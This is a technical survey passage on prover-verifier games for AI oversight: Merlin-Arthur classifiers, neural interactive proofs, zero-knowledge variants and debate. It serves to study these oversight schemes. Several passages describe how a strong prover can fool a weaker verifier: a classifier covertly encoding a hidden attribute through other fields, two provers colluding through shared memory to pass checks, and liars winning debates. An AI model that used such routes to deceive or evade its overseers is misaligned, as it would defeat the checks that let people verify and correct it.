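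Arthur must also judge each feature on its own. Wäldchen and colleagues show by example that the precision guarantee fails in *debate*, where two provers compete and the verifier sees what both have sent. Suppose each input is a pair of neighbouring whole numbers, such as 3 and 4, and the class depends on whether the larger number is even. Except at the ends of the range, a single number gives no information about the class, since 3 belongs both to the pair 3, 4 and to the pair 2, 3. But if Merlin always sends the smaller number, Arthur can infer the pair, and in debate Morgana cannot mislead him. If she also sends the smaller number, he still infers the right pair, and if she sends the larger one, he has both. He never errs, even though each feature is uninformative on its own. When Arthur sees only one number at a time, Morgana can send the 4 from the pair 3, 4, and he will wrongly infer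 4, 5.

The experiments fit the theory on small problems. Wäldchen and colleagues used pairs of digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten images, and estimated the precision directly by searching the collection for other images that share the feature Merlin chose. The bound, which assumes that κ and α are moderate, was always below the estimate. It was close when Merlin could show many pixels and dropped sharply when he could show only a few, partly because Arthur then tended to give up on one of the two classes. It was also loose when Merlin was a trained network and Morgana was an optimiser that could search each test image afresh, which put Merlin at a disadvantage. Wäldchen and colleagues take the results as evidence for their assumption, but say that it needs testing on more datasets.

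Their other experiment shows how soundness helps when a developer wants to hide something. They trained a classifier on census records to accept only men, let Merlin reveal a single field, and penalised him for revealing sex. With γ at 0, so that Morgana had no influence on training, Merlin hid sex but signalled it by revealing education for men and working hours for women. With γ at 0.67 and the same penalty, Morgana could have exploited that code, and Merlin went back to revealing sex. When they raised the penalty further, he hid it, but accuracy fell to 0.45, roughly that of guessing, and the classifier stopped discriminating.

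This experiment left out the fields for marital status and relationship, which correlate strongly with sex in the data. Had they been included, Merlin could have used them to communicate sex, and Morgana could not have countered this because the fields really are informative. The bound shows that a feature is associated with the class in the data, but not that the feature is the cause or that the decision is fair, so someone still has to examine the features and judge.

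## A learned verifier that asks questions: neural interactive proofs with one prover, two provers and zero knowledge

Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier ask about whatever a one-message proof leaves out. In their one-prover protocol, *nip* (neural interactive proof), the prover and verifier take turns, and the verifier decides when to stop and give its verdict. For example, the verifier can ask what value a variable holds after the third pass through a loop, run those three passes itself and compare the results. A prover that lies about the program doesn't know which pass the verifier will ask about.

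The questions the verifier learns to ask from its labelled examples depend on the losses. Hammond and Adam-Day chose theirs so that the game's equilibria would be valid proof systems, and their Theorem 8 claims that the two match exactly. This is true for exact equilibria, but the theorem concerns approximate ones, and its tolerances are so wide that the equivalence fails.

### Four conditions and two worst-case losses

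nip is meant as a special case of the prover-verifier game, whose four conditions the formal definition makes precise. The deciding verifier's loss must fall exactly when its answers are right more often. Verifiers count as too weak to solve the problem alone if, whatever they do, their losses stay far above the lowest possible value when the provers send random messages. A prover counts as strong enough if it could bring the verifier's loss down to that value by giving the verdict itself. Interests diverge if some change of strategies lowers a verifier's loss without lowering a prover's.

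For nip, let c be the verifier's error probability on the true claim where it does worst, and s its error probability on the false claim where it does worst, both when it talks to one particular prover p. The losses are

Lᵥ = c + s for the verifier and Lₚ = c − s for the prover.

Both players lose when the verifier rejects a true claim, and the prover gains when the verifier accepts a false one.

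In the earlier example with rules A, B and C, log loss led the verifier to put weight 0.8 on rule C, which is wrong on two rare claims, so both errors were 0.8. The nip loss doesn't depend on how often each claim comes up. Under it, a verifier that puts weight g on C and splits the rest equally between A and B has c = g, and s is the larger of g and (1 − g)/2. The sum c + s is smallest at g = 0, where the verifier flips a fair coin to choose between A and B. This verifier is valid and has a loss of 0.5.

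For the same reason, nip does not meet the condition on accuracy as written. In the earlier example, one broken program in 10,000 always fools the verifier, which is therefore right 99.99% of the time but has a nip loss of 1. A verifier that errs with probability 0.3 on every program is right only 70% of the time, yet its loss is lower, at 0.6. The condition suits a loss based on average accuracy, but nip is designed to measure worst-case error. This does not affect Theorem 8, because its proof does not use the four conditions.

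The prover's loss rewards a powerful system for getting better at convincing a weaker one of false claims. Hammond and Adam-Day warn in their ethics statement that systems trained to persuade other AI systems might also learn to manipulate people.

### The proof of Theorem 8

The theorem concerns any decision problem that has a valid proof system. It states that a pair of strategies in nip is such a system if and only if it is an approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. "Approximate" means that each player's loss comes within some tolerance of the best it could achieve. The theorem itself leaves the tolerances open, and the proof sets them as follows:

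- *Prover:* eₚ = 1 − m, where m is the lowest verifier's loss in any valid proof system.
- *Verifier:* eᵥ = 1 − w, where w is the lowest loss the verifier can guarantee itself if the prover may choose any reply within eₚ of its best one.

The proof then takes each direction in turn. Suppose first that the pair (p, v) is valid, but that the prover could lower its loss by eₚ or more by switching to its best reply p′, which gives errors c′ and s′. Then c − s ≥ c′ − s′ + eₚ. Adding 2s to both sides and using s ≥ s′ gives

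c + s ≥ c′ + s′ + eₚ ≥ m + eₚ = 1.

But a valid system has c + s < 1, so the prover must have been within its tolerance after all.

For the other direction, Hammond and Adam-Day start from an approximate equilibrium. Among the prover's approximate best replies, they take those that fool the verifier most often on false claims, and from these they choose the one that does best on true claims. If the two errors with this prover summed to 1 or more, the verifier's loss would be at least w + eᵥ, which is 1 by definition, and the verifier could lower that loss by at least eᵥ with another strategy. The sum is therefore below 1, and they conclude that the system is valid.

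### How wide the tolerances are

If some proof system has both errors at 1%, then m is at most 0.02 and eₚ is at least 0.98. The prover's loss ranges from −1 to 1, so the prover can fall short of its best possible loss by nearly half that range and still count as playing an equilibrium. This requirement on the prover gets looser as the best available proof system improves.

The tolerance can reach 1 without a perfect verifier, because m depends only on how the chosen prover behaves. In one round of the protocol for graphs that are not isomorphic, a cheating prover succeeds half the time. Suppose the verifier also rejects whenever the prover concedes, and the chosen prover concedes whenever the graphs are isomorphic. The system is still valid, with a soundness error of 1/2, but the verifier never makes a mistake with this prover, so m = 0 and eₚ = 1.

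The same example shows a gap in the first half of the proof, which assumes s ≥ s′. The definition of soundness covers every prover, while s measures only p, and a prover that concedes can have s = 0 although its best reply has s′ = 1/2. To repair this half, let s* be the soundness error over all provers and c₀ the lowest error on true claims that any prover achieves against v. The prover's possible gain is (c − c₀) + (s* − s), which is less than 1 − (c₀ + s) because validity gives c + s* < 1. A prover that argues as well as possible for true claims and behaves like p on false ones also forms a valid system with v, and the verifier's loss there is c₀ + s. That loss is at least m, so the gain is less than 1 − m, as required. The repair requires a prover that can play one way on true claims and another on false ones.

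The other half has a bigger problem, because the result depends on which prover's behaviour counts towards the verifier's loss. Suppose a prover can send nothing, the word "yes", or evidence that exists only for working programs. A verifier that accepts only when it receives evidence is perfect, so eₚ = 1.

First suppose the verifier's loss is its loss with the actual prover in the pair. The verifier ignores evidence and accepts with probability 0.9 when it reads "yes", and an honest prover says "yes" exactly when the program works. Then c = 0.1 and s = 0, and both players have a loss of 0.1. The prover could lower its loss by 0.9, to −0.8, by always saying "yes", but this gain is below its tolerance. The verifier's loss is well below 1. The pair therefore counts as an approximate equilibrium, although a prover that always says "yes" would get broken programs accepted with probability 0.9.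 The completeness and soundness errors sum to exactly 1, so the system is invalid.

The definition of a Stackelberg equilibrium suggests a different reading, in which the verifier's loss is the worst it can suffer from any approximate best reply. The trusting verifier then fails, as it should, but so do good ones. For example, a verifier that always accepts evidence and accepts a bare "yes" with probability 0.1 has a completeness error of 0 and a soundness error of 0.1. Suppose the prover says "yes" for broken programs, and for working ones sends evidence one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing. The prover's loss is 0.89, which is within 1 of the best possible loss, −0.1. The verifier's loss against this prover is 1.09, more than if it had ignored the conversation and flipped a coin. Hammond and Adam-Day do not check the verifier's side of the equilibrium in the first half of their proof,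 and on this reading the check fails.

### What the theorem offers someone who trains the game

When both tolerances are zero, the prover plays an exact best reply. It argues as well as possible for true claims and cheats as well as possible on false ones, so the verifier's loss equals its true completeness error plus its true soundness error. A verifier that leads and minimises this loss achieves the lowest available sum. If the available strategies include a valid system, that sum is below 1, so every exact equilibrium of nip is valid. The game with log losses lacks this guarantee. A valid system need not be an exact equilibrium of nip, because a valid verifier may not have the lowest loss.

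Training never reaches an exact equilibrium, so a developer needs to know how much slack is safe. Let g be the amount by which the prover could still lower its loss against the current verifier. One option open to the prover is to keep its behaviour on true claims and switch to the best possible cheating on false ones, which would lower its loss by s* − s. This cannot exceed g, so

s* ≤ s + g.

The true soundness error is at most the observed error plus the prover's slack. If training ends with a verifier loss of 0.15 and a slack of 0.05, the errors sum to at most 0.2 and the system is valid. For the trusting verifier above, the loss is 0.1 and the slack is 0.9, so the bound is 1, which provides no assurance.

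So a low verifier loss means little until someone has shown that the prover has almost nothing left to gain. The attacks that Anil and colleagues ran on a frozen verifier can show that this slack is large, but not that it is small. Both c and s must also be worst-case errors over all inputs, but a developer can measure errors on only some inputs.

### Worst-case loss from a finite sample

The simplest response to this last difficulty is to minimise the average loss on the available examples and hope that the worst case follows. Proposition 9 gives two conditions under which it does:

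- *Worst-case uniform convergence.* With enough random examples, the worst loss over all inputs exceeds the worst loss in the sample by at most ε, for every strategy at once.
- *ρ-worst-case robustness.* In the sample, the strategy with the lowest average loss has a worst-case loss at most ρ + ε above the lowest one achievable.

If both hold, then with probability 1 − δ the strategy with the lowest average loss in the sample has a worst-case loss, over all inputs, at most ρ + ε above the best possible. The proof adds the two gaps, with ε/2 in each. The remaining term is never positive, since a strategy's worst loss on a sample cannot exceed its worst loss over all inputs.

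Hammond and Adam-Day give a lemma on when the first condition holds in regression problems, where the task is to predict a number. The condition holds if the input space is compact and every strategy's loss differs between any two inputs by at most L times the distance between them. The required sample size then depends on how many balls of radius ε/2L are needed to cover the input space, since the sample must contain a point in each.

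This is of almost no use for programs. If distance is the number of changed characters, and changing one character can break a working program, then a verifier that accepts everything has a loss of 0 on the working program and 1 on the broken one, so L is at least 1. The balls have a radius below 1/2, so each contains only one program, and the sample has to include every program. Small edits also break programs in practice. In the dataset that Hammond and Adam-Day built for their experiments, the median bug took seven changed characters.

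The second condition is that hard inputs are common. For any strategy, at least a fraction φ(τ) of inputs must have a loss within τ of the worst. Let W be the worst-case loss of the strategy with the lowest average loss. Then ρ is the smallest value of (1 − φ(τ))W + φ(τ)τ over all τ. If 90% of inputs come within 0.05 of the worst loss for every strategy, ρ is at most 0.1W + 0.045. If only one program in 10,000 fools the verifier, W is 1 and ρ is at least 0.9999, so the bound no longer excludes anything. A competent prover looks for such rare programs, so the conditions fail in the cases that matter most for oversight. Hammond and Adam-Day say they only mean to roughly indicate the kind of problem in which the average is a good enough target.

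Proposition 10 replaces the fixed sample with an adversary, which chooses one true claim and one false claim to maximize the verifier's total error on them. The prover and verifier receive their nip losses on just these two claims. The verifier commits first, then the prover, then the adversary. Since the adversary chooses each claim separately, a perfect adversary finds the worst true claim and the worst false claim, and the losses become the same as in nip. A pair (p, v) is therefore an approximate equilibrium of nip if and only if adding some adversary to it gives an approximate equilibrium of the three-player game.

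The proposition allows the adversary no margin of error and requires it to be able to output any input. Hammond and Adam-Day concede that such an adversary may not be available. The adversary also needs the right labels, because it has to submit one program that works and one that doesn't. A failed test is enough to show that a program is broken, but to know that a program works, the adversary would need the same judgment that the verifier is trying to learn, unless it uses programs that people have already checked. If it misses the one program that the verifier gets wrong, the training loss will look better than it is, just as a weak Morgana makes a Merlin-Arthur classifier look sound.

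### Finding the leader's strategy

Even with the right losses, ordinary training takes no account of how the prover will reply to a change in the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day take their remedy from Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*. The prover learns fast and the verifier slowly, so that the prover is always close to its best reply, and the verifier's gradient includes a correction for how that reply will shift. With θₚ and θᵥ for the networks' parameters and αₚ and αᵥ for their step sizes, the updates are

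θₚ ← θₚ − αₚ ∇ₚLₚ

θᵥ ← θᵥ − αᵥ [∇ᵥLᵥ − ∇ₚLᵥ (∇ₚ²Lₚ)⁻¹ ∇ₚᵥLₚ].

The ratio αᵥ/αₚ must shrink to zero over time. (Hammond and Adam-Day print the second line without the square brackets. The form here follows from the total derivative that Fiez and colleagues use.)

An example with one number per player shows what the correction does. Let v be the verifier's leniency and p the prover's boldness in cheating, with Lₚ = ½(p − v)² and Lᵥ = ½(v − 2)² + p. The prover's best reply is p = v. A verifier that treats p as fixed moves to v = 2, the prover responds with p = 2, and the verifier's loss is 2. The correction adds 1 to the verifier's gradient, because each unit increase in v raises p by one unit. The gradient becomes v − 1, and the verifier settles at v = 1 with a loss of 1.5.

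Fiez and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, these updates converge to Stackelberg equilibria. nip is not zero-sum, because Lᵥ + Lₚ = 2c, which varies with how the players treat true claims. For games of this kind, only local convergence is guaranteed, meaning that training that starts close enough to a stable equilibrium will, with high probability, end up near it. A verifier at a local equilibrium cannot improve through small changes, but a quite different way of questioning might do much better, so the argument that exact equilibria are valid no longer applies.

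The analysis also assumes that the losses have continuous second derivatives. But a worst-case loss is a maximum over inputs, so it has a kink wherever the worst input changes. Training the verifier on its current worst program will cause such changes constantly, because a different program then becomes the worst.

The correction also contains the matrix inverse that is infeasible to compute for large provers. Replacing the inverse with a step size gives LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in which each player anticipates one learning step of the other and tries to influence it. According to *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), the term that produces this influence can push the players away from points where neither has a reason to move. A variant called LookAhead drops the term and converges locally to stable points of this kind, but it can no longer shape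 the opponent's behaviour. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest interpolating between LOLA and LookAhead, which keeps the local convergence.

But the points these methods converge to are not necessarily the ones a leader wants. In the leniency example, both ordinary gradients vanish only at v = 2, p = 2, while the Stackelberg equilibrium is at v = 1, so the interpolated method's guarantee applies to the wrong point. In their ICLR slides, Hammond and Adam-Day call Stackelberg equilibria challenging to reach and say that there is "still much progress to be made on training algorithms". Their experiments leave out some of the more advanced methods they describe.

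### Two provers that cannot talk to each other

In *mnip*, the version of nip with several provers, the verifier questions two provers over separate channels. It can learn more this way than from either prover alone, because each prover's answers have to fit the other's. Both provers have the same loss as the prover in nip.

Suppose four points are each joined to the other three by lines, and two provers claim that the points can be coloured with three colours so that no two joined points share a colour. The claim is false, since two of the four points must share a colour. The verifier picks one of the six lines at random and asks the first prover for the colours of both ends. It then picks one of those ends at random and asks the second prover for that point's colour. It accepts if the first prover's two colours differ and both provers give the same colour for the point they were both asked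 about.

The second prover is told only one point, so its answers amount to a fixed colouring, in which some line has the same colour at both ends. The verifier picks that line with probability at least 1/6. The first prover must then name two different colours, so it contradicts the second prover on at least one end. The verifier checks such an end with probability at least 1/2. The provers therefore fail each round with probability at least 1/12, and their chance of passing 159 rounds is below one in a million. Agreeing on random numbers in advance doesn't help them, because the argument holds for every value of those numbers. But if the second prover learns which line the verifier picked, the two can pass every round.

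Colourings have short certificates, so this claim did not need two provers. Two provers help when the table supporting a claim has exponentially many entries. Such a table is too large to write out or read, but the verifier can ask two isolated provers for a few entries, and they have to answer as if the table existed. Babai, Fortnow and Lund's protocol for NEXP also makes the provers encode the table so that a false claim produces errors in many places, because the verifier would almost never ask for a single wrong entry.

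Theorem 11 extends Theorem 8's claim to mnip. Soundness now means that no pair of provers can fool the verifier, and the equilibrium is *correlated*, meaning the provers may agree on a joint strategy and share a source of random numbers before the questions start. Because the provers have identical losses, Hammond and Adam-Day treat them as a single player with two separate outputs. They then repeat the earlier proof with the same kind of tolerances, so the theorem has the same weakness.

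The two-prover protocol also depends on keeping the provers isolated. The rules of the game impose this isolation. The provers don't learn to respect it, since both gain when the verifier accepts a false claim and would use any link they found. They can be two copies of one network, because the theorem already lets them agree on everything beforehand. But the protocol fails if information about the current questions passes between them, for example through a shared memory, a file that both can edit, or a verifier that quotes one prover's answer to the other.

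### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A prover's answers can reveal more than whether its claim is true. If outsiders can question a company's model at will, they may be able to train a copy on its answers. Hammond and Adam-Day give this as one reason to limit what a prover reveals. They also expect that many AI systems will one day query one another, and that some will have private information or dangerous abilities that should not spread through those queries.

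A proof is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. This is tested with a *simulator*, an algorithm no more powerful than the verifier that generates the whole conversation without talking to the prover. If the simulated conversations look like the real ones, the verifier could have generated them itself and so has learned nothing from the prover. The distance between real and simulated conversations is half the sum, over all possible conversations, of the absolute difference between each one's real and simulated probabilities. A proof system is εₖ-statistically zero-knowledge if for every verifier there is a simulator that keeps this distance at or below εₖ on all true claims.

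The protocol for non-isomorphic graphs shows why the words "every verifier" matter. An honest verifier already knows which graph it shuffled, so a simulator can toss the coin, shuffle the graph and write down the prover's reply, and the distance is zero. But a dishonest verifier might have a third graph and want to know which of the two it matches. It can send this graph in place of a shuffled one and learn the match from the prover's answer.

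The protocol *zk-nip* turns the test into a game by adding to nip a simulator, which tries to imitate real conversations, and a dishonest verifier, which tries to draw out conversations that the simulator cannot imitate. The simulator's loss is the distance between real and simulated conversations on the worst input, and the dishonest verifier's loss is minus that distance. Both are told whether the claim is true, and the distance also counts on false claims, which makes the requirement stricter than the definition. The prover also has the goal of keeping the distance small, but only as a second priority. Otherwise it could avoid revealing anything by sending the same message every time, but that message would not prove the claim.

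Theorem 12 assumes that the problem has a valid εₖ-statistically zero-knowledge proof system, and that no valid system achieves a smaller εₖ. Under these assumptions, every approximate equilibrium of zk-nip in which the verifier commits first and the prover second is such a system. Unlike the earlier theorems, it does not include the converse. The converse can fail, partly because a system may reveal nothing about true claims, as the definition demands, and still leak information on false ones, which the game penalises. The proof also relies on the doubtful half of Theorem 8. It breaks ties between equally good strategies in the prover's favour, whereas the definition of a verifier-leading equilibrium assumes the reply that is worst for the verifier.

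In training, the measured leakage is only as reliable as the dishonest verifier. If the verifier asks poor questions, the simulator will easily imitate the answers and the prover will seem to reveal little. Hammond and Adam-Day also note that a verifier learns nothing from a zero-knowledge prover that it could use on the next problem.

### Seven protocols compared

Hammond and Adam-Day compare their four protocols with three earlier ones. In the table, *adp* ("abstract decision problem") is the one-message game of Anil and colleagues, *mac* is the Merlin-Arthur classifier, and *debate* is a protocol in which two provers argue for opposite answers. The number of rounds includes the verdict, and T stands for a number that is not fixed at two.

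| Protocol | Provers | Verifiers | Rounds | Complexity class | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adp | 1 | 1 | 2 | NP | no |
| debate | 2 | 1 | T | PSPACE | no |
| mac | 2 | 1 | 2 | MA | no |
| nip | 1 | 1 | T | PSPACE | no |
| mnip | 2 | 1 | T | NEXP | no |
| zk-nip | 1 | 3 | T | PSPACE | yes |
| zk-mnip | 2 | 3 | T | NEXP | yes |

The complexity classes are defined for provers with unlimited computing power and verifiers that run in polynomial time, not for trained networks. nip has its label because its rules allow the conversations in Shamir's theorem, so a valid proof system exists for every problem in PSPACE. This does not depend on the disputed half of Theorem 8, but it does depend on the absence of an oracle such as human judgment. The label for mac was added after Hammond and Adam-Day's first version, which had a question mark in its place.

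The entry for zk-nip is too strong. Lance Fortnow, and William Aiello and Johan Håstad, showed in the late 1980s that if a problem has a statistically zero-knowledge proof with negligible leakage, then short conversations with a constant number of messages can prove its true claims and disprove its false ones. Most theorists believe that PSPACE contains problems much harder than that. For those problems, the system that Theorem 12 assumes could exist only if εₖ were large enough to allow real leakage. This difficulty does not arise with two isolated provers. Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Wigderson proved in 1988 that every problem with a two-prover proof also has one that leaks nothing, so NEXP is the right class for zk-mnip. Theorem 12 covers only the one-prover game.

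## Debate between two provers of unlimited power

The two provers in mnip want the same verdict, so the verifier keeps them apart and compares their answers. In *debate* the provers want opposite verdicts, and each reads everything the other writes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly:

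1. The two provers, Alice and Bob, see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The verifier reads the exchange and names the winner.

The game is zero-sum, so one prover's win is the other's loss. The debates are needed only for training, after which the system can state its answer without a debate.

In the programming example, Alice might claim that the program meets the specification. Bob replies that it crashes on empty files. Alice says that line 40 catches empty files, and Bob answers that the crash occurs on line 12, before the program gets there. The verifier now has to read only lines 12 to 40. A prover that changes the subject concedes the point in dispute and loses, even if it has other good points. The full justification for an answer is a huge tree of claims and replies, but the verifier sees only one path through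 it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a move is good but can watch two strong players finish the game and then count the score.

### One path through a quantified formula

A small formula shows why one path can be enough. Let a, b and c each be 0 or 1, and let F be the condition "a or b is 1, and b differs from c". Alice claims:

there is an a such that for every b there is a c that makes F true.

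Alice chooses a and c, the values that the claim says exist, and Bob chooses b, because the claim must hold for every b. Alice sets a = 1. If Bob sets b = 0, she sets c = 1, and if he sets b = 1, she sets c = 0. The verifier puts the three values into F, finds that it is true, and accepts. If Alice had set a = 0, Bob could have won by setting b = 0.

If we swap a and c, Alice claims that there is a c such that for every b there is an a that makes F true. This claim is false because Alice has to name c first, Bob then sets b to the same value, and no choice of a makes F true.

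The same reasoning works for formulas of any length. If the claim is true, Alice always has a move that keeps it true, and no move of Bob's can make it false. If it is false, the roles are reversed. The last position therefore has the same truth value as the original claim, so the verifier only has to evaluate that position. With 40 variables, this means checking one of about a trillion possible settings.

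If only Alice makes a statement, the game decides the problems in NP, just like the one-message game. Each further exchange can add harder problems, and when the number of statements may grow polynomially with the input, debate decides exactly the problems in PSPACE. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* recounts that Ashok Chandra and Larry Stockmeyer published this result in 1976, before it was used in AI safety.

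### Halving a long computation

PSPACE includes computations that run for exponentially many steps. A short debate can still cover one if the debaters repeatedly halve the part in dispute. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 12 primes from 0 to 31, although there are 11. In each round she has to split her total between the two halves of the disputed range, and Bob picks a half for which her figure is wrong.

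| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Her split | True split | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | 12 | 6 + 6 | 6 + 5 | 16–31 |
| 16–31 | 6 | 3 + 3 | 3 + 2 | 24–31 |
| 24–31 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 0 + 2 | 24–27 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 24–25 |
| 24–25 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 25 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 25 is prime, and the verifier finds that 25 = 5 × 5. The verifier had to check five additions and one number. If a total is wrong, at least one of its halves must also be wrong, so splitting it differently would not help her.

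For a general computation, Alice states what the machine's memory contains at the start, in the middle and at the end. Bob picks the half in which the later state does not follow from the earlier one, and Alice then states the midpoint of that half. Forty rounds reduce a dispute about a trillion steps to a single step, which the verifier checks directly. Each memory state is short enough to write down because the machine has only polynomial memory.

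This proof relativises, meaning that it still holds when every party can query the same oracle. If the last disputed step is a question to the oracle, the verifier asks the oracle the same question. In the other direction, a machine with polynomial memory and the same oracle can search the whole tree of possible debates to find who wins. Shamir's theorem, by contrast, fails relative to Fortnow and Sipser's oracle A, because there is a kind of claim about A for which a single prover cannot always prove the true ones. A debate can settle these claims because every false one has a short certificate, so the verifier accepts unless Bob shows one.

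The second prover therefore matters most when reasoning depends on human judgment. If a long argument appeals to the client's taste a billion times, a debate can settle it with one question to the client. This works only if both provers can predict the client's answers and the client always answers the same question the same way. If steps involve chance, Alice can choose outcomes that each look plausible but together are extremely unlikely, and no single step will expose her. Irving and colleagues point out that the theorem still holds if the random numbers are fixed in advance, but they doubt that trained systems could learn the resulting protocol.

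### Why one prover has to be truthful and able

In the earlier definition, soundness holds against every prover. In a debate, soundness holds against every Alice only if Bob argues as well as possible for the truth, and completeness holds against every Bob if Alice does the same. Under this weaker definition, both errors are zero even though the verifier uses no randomness.

A deterministic polynomial-time verifier limits a protocol with one prover to NP, but it does not limit debate in this way. The record of a debate that Alice wins is not a certificate for her claim, because she can win with a false claim if Bob plays badly. If both provers argue for the same false claim, the verifier accepts it.

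Irving and colleagues let each prover choose its own answer, so neither is assigned to defend the truth and both may give the same answer. They hope that a true answer wins more often, so that provers trained to win will choose it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) makes this precise for its own protocols, in which the prover with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even if its computing time is limited. But this applies to provers that play well, and training may produce worse ones. For instance, both provers might learn to be honest and then forget how to expose a lie, after which one could start lying again and win for a while.

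The provers also need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both. That removes any difference in general ability, but it does not ensure that Bob can find every flaw Alice can hide. Two copies of a network may also miss the same things. Moving first or second can be an advantage too, which a developer can offset by running each debate a second time with the order reversed.

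Even a small chance that Bob errs in each round adds up over a long debate. Suppose Alice has miscounted the primes among the first million numbers, and in each round Bob has a 5% chance of picking a half for which her count is correct. If he does, she can tell the truth from then on and win. The dispute takes 20 rounds, so Bob gets through without a mistake with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To win 99% of the time, he would have to choose correctly with a probability of about 99.95% in each round.

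### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The example with primes shows why this could be true. Alice has to defend her false total wherever Bob challenges it, while he needs to find only one weak point. Each answer she gives also commits her to a smaller falsehood that is easier to check. They consider this an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not others.

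Debate can fail if a false conclusion doesn't break down into smaller claims of which one is clearly false. False claims about totals do break down this way, because totals are sums. But suppose Alice argues that a program is malicious from ten weak clues, each of which could have an innocent explanation. If Bob explains one away, the verifier may wrongly dismiss the whole case. Irving and colleagues suggest that provers state how confident they are in each point, so that Bob can attack a weak clue only if Alice has overstated it. They concede that people find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

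The verifier can also go wrong at the last step. People tend to accept an argument more readily if they already believe its conclusion. If both provers take a premise for granted and the human judge wrongly rejects it, neither may think to defend it. In technical debates, the last step may contain words the judge does not know. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, which the provers narrow down to one inference in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. A person may be able to check the form of that inference without understanding its terms, but perhaps not reliably. And when provers have limited computing power, there may be flaws that neither can find.

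Irving and colleagues tested the claim on the MNIST digits. They trained a network to recognise a digit from six bright pixels picked at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time. This network then served as the verifier in debates where one player named the true digit and the other a false one. The players took turns revealing bright pixels, three each, and the verifier decided which digit fitted them better. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though an image counted as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time.

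So honesty had an advantage, which was larger when the liar had to commit to a claim. In many of the successful lies, the liar passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the players could reveal only bright pixels. To prove that a 5 is not an 8, the honest player would have to show a dark pixel where an 8 has a stroke, which the rules did not allow. A lie that is easy to refute in principle can therefore still win if the rules prevent the honest player from showing the evidence against it.

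### Cross-examination

Debate as described so far has a weakness when the evidence is too large to write down. Suppose a short rule describes a graph with exponentially many points, and Alice claims that it can be coloured with three colours so that no two joined points have the same colour. Whichever line Bob challenges, she can make up two different colours for its ends. The verifier sees only one path through the argument, so it never finds out that her answers to different challenges would contradict each other.

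*Cross-examination* lets Bob question copies of Alice, each of which sees only its own question, and then show the verifier a few of their answers. If two copies give the same point different colours, he shows those two answers. If the copies always agree, some line must have the same colour at both ends, as in the four-point example, and Bob shows the answers for that line. An honest Alice has a real colouring, so her copies never contradict each other.

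Colouring problems of this kind are as hard as any problem in NEXP, so cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Babai, Fortnow and Lund's protocol also reaches NEXP, but its provers have to encode the colouring so that random questions can reveal an error, whereas in a debate Bob finds the bad line himself.

In ordinary language, the same evasion often relies on an ambiguous word. Alice says that the program handles all "short" files correctly, and that the specification requires nothing more. When Bob attacks the first claim, she says that "short" means under 100 characters, and when he attacks the second, she says it means under 1,000. If he asks an isolated copy of Alice what "short" means before choosing his attack, she has to settle on one meaning, and he can attack whichever claim is false under it. This works only if the copy cannot tell which attack he is planning.

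### How many bits the verifier has to read

A debate may be far shorter than the tree of possible arguments and still be too long for a person to read. In 1995, Anne Condon, Joan Feigenbaum, Carsten Lund and Peter Shor showed that every problem in PSPACE has a debate of polynomial length in which the verifier reads only a constant number of bits and tosses a number of coins proportional to the logarithm of the input length. The verifier always accepts a true claim if Alice argues well, and rejects a false claim with at least some fixed probability if Bob argues well.

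The provers have to encode such a debate. Without encoding, a winning record and a losing one can differ in a single bit, such as Bob's choice of b in the small formula, and a verifier that reads a few bits at random would usually miss it. Drucker has the provers use a code designed for two-way conversation over a noisy line. If the claim is false, Bob can then ensure that the record differs in a fixed fraction of its bits from every record that would let Alice win. At the end, Alice adds a proof that she has won, which the verifier can spot-check. If one spot check exposes a false claim with probability 10%, 132 independent checks of the same record reduce the soundness error to below one in a million.

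This is of little direct use to a human judge. The encoded record is unreadable, and the final proof refers to every part of the circuit that computes the verifier's verdict, but nobody has such a circuit for a person's judgment.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the verifier's work without needing this encoding. The *debate query complexity* of a problem is the smallest number of bits that a verifier must read, from the input and the debate together, so that the truthful prover can always win. The verifier uses no randomness, and can choose which bits to read next based on those it has already read. The length of the debate does not count towards this number.

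Their main tool is a bound for any debate whose verdict a circuit of m gates can compute, where each gate combines two bits into one. They show that log₂ m + 3 queries are enough:

1. Alice and Bob hold the debate as before.
2. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the verifier's circuit.
3. Bob either points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs or, if Alice's own figures give him the win, points to the final gate.
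4. The verifier reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ m bits, and then the gate's output and its two inputs.

For the small formula, the circuit has three gates: one for "a or b", one for "b differs from c", and one that combines the two. Suppose all three variables are 1. The second gate should then output 0, so Alice has lost. If she writes 1 instead, Bob points to that gate, and the verifier sees that its inputs are equal but its output is 1. The pointer takes two bits and the check three, so the verifier reads five bits, although the three variables would have been enough to evaluate the formula directly. But the number of bits read grows only with the logarithm of the circuit's size, and for a million gates it is 23.

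In this technique, Alice commits to a complete calculation and Bob points to the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also call this cross-examination, although nobody questions isolated copies of a prover.

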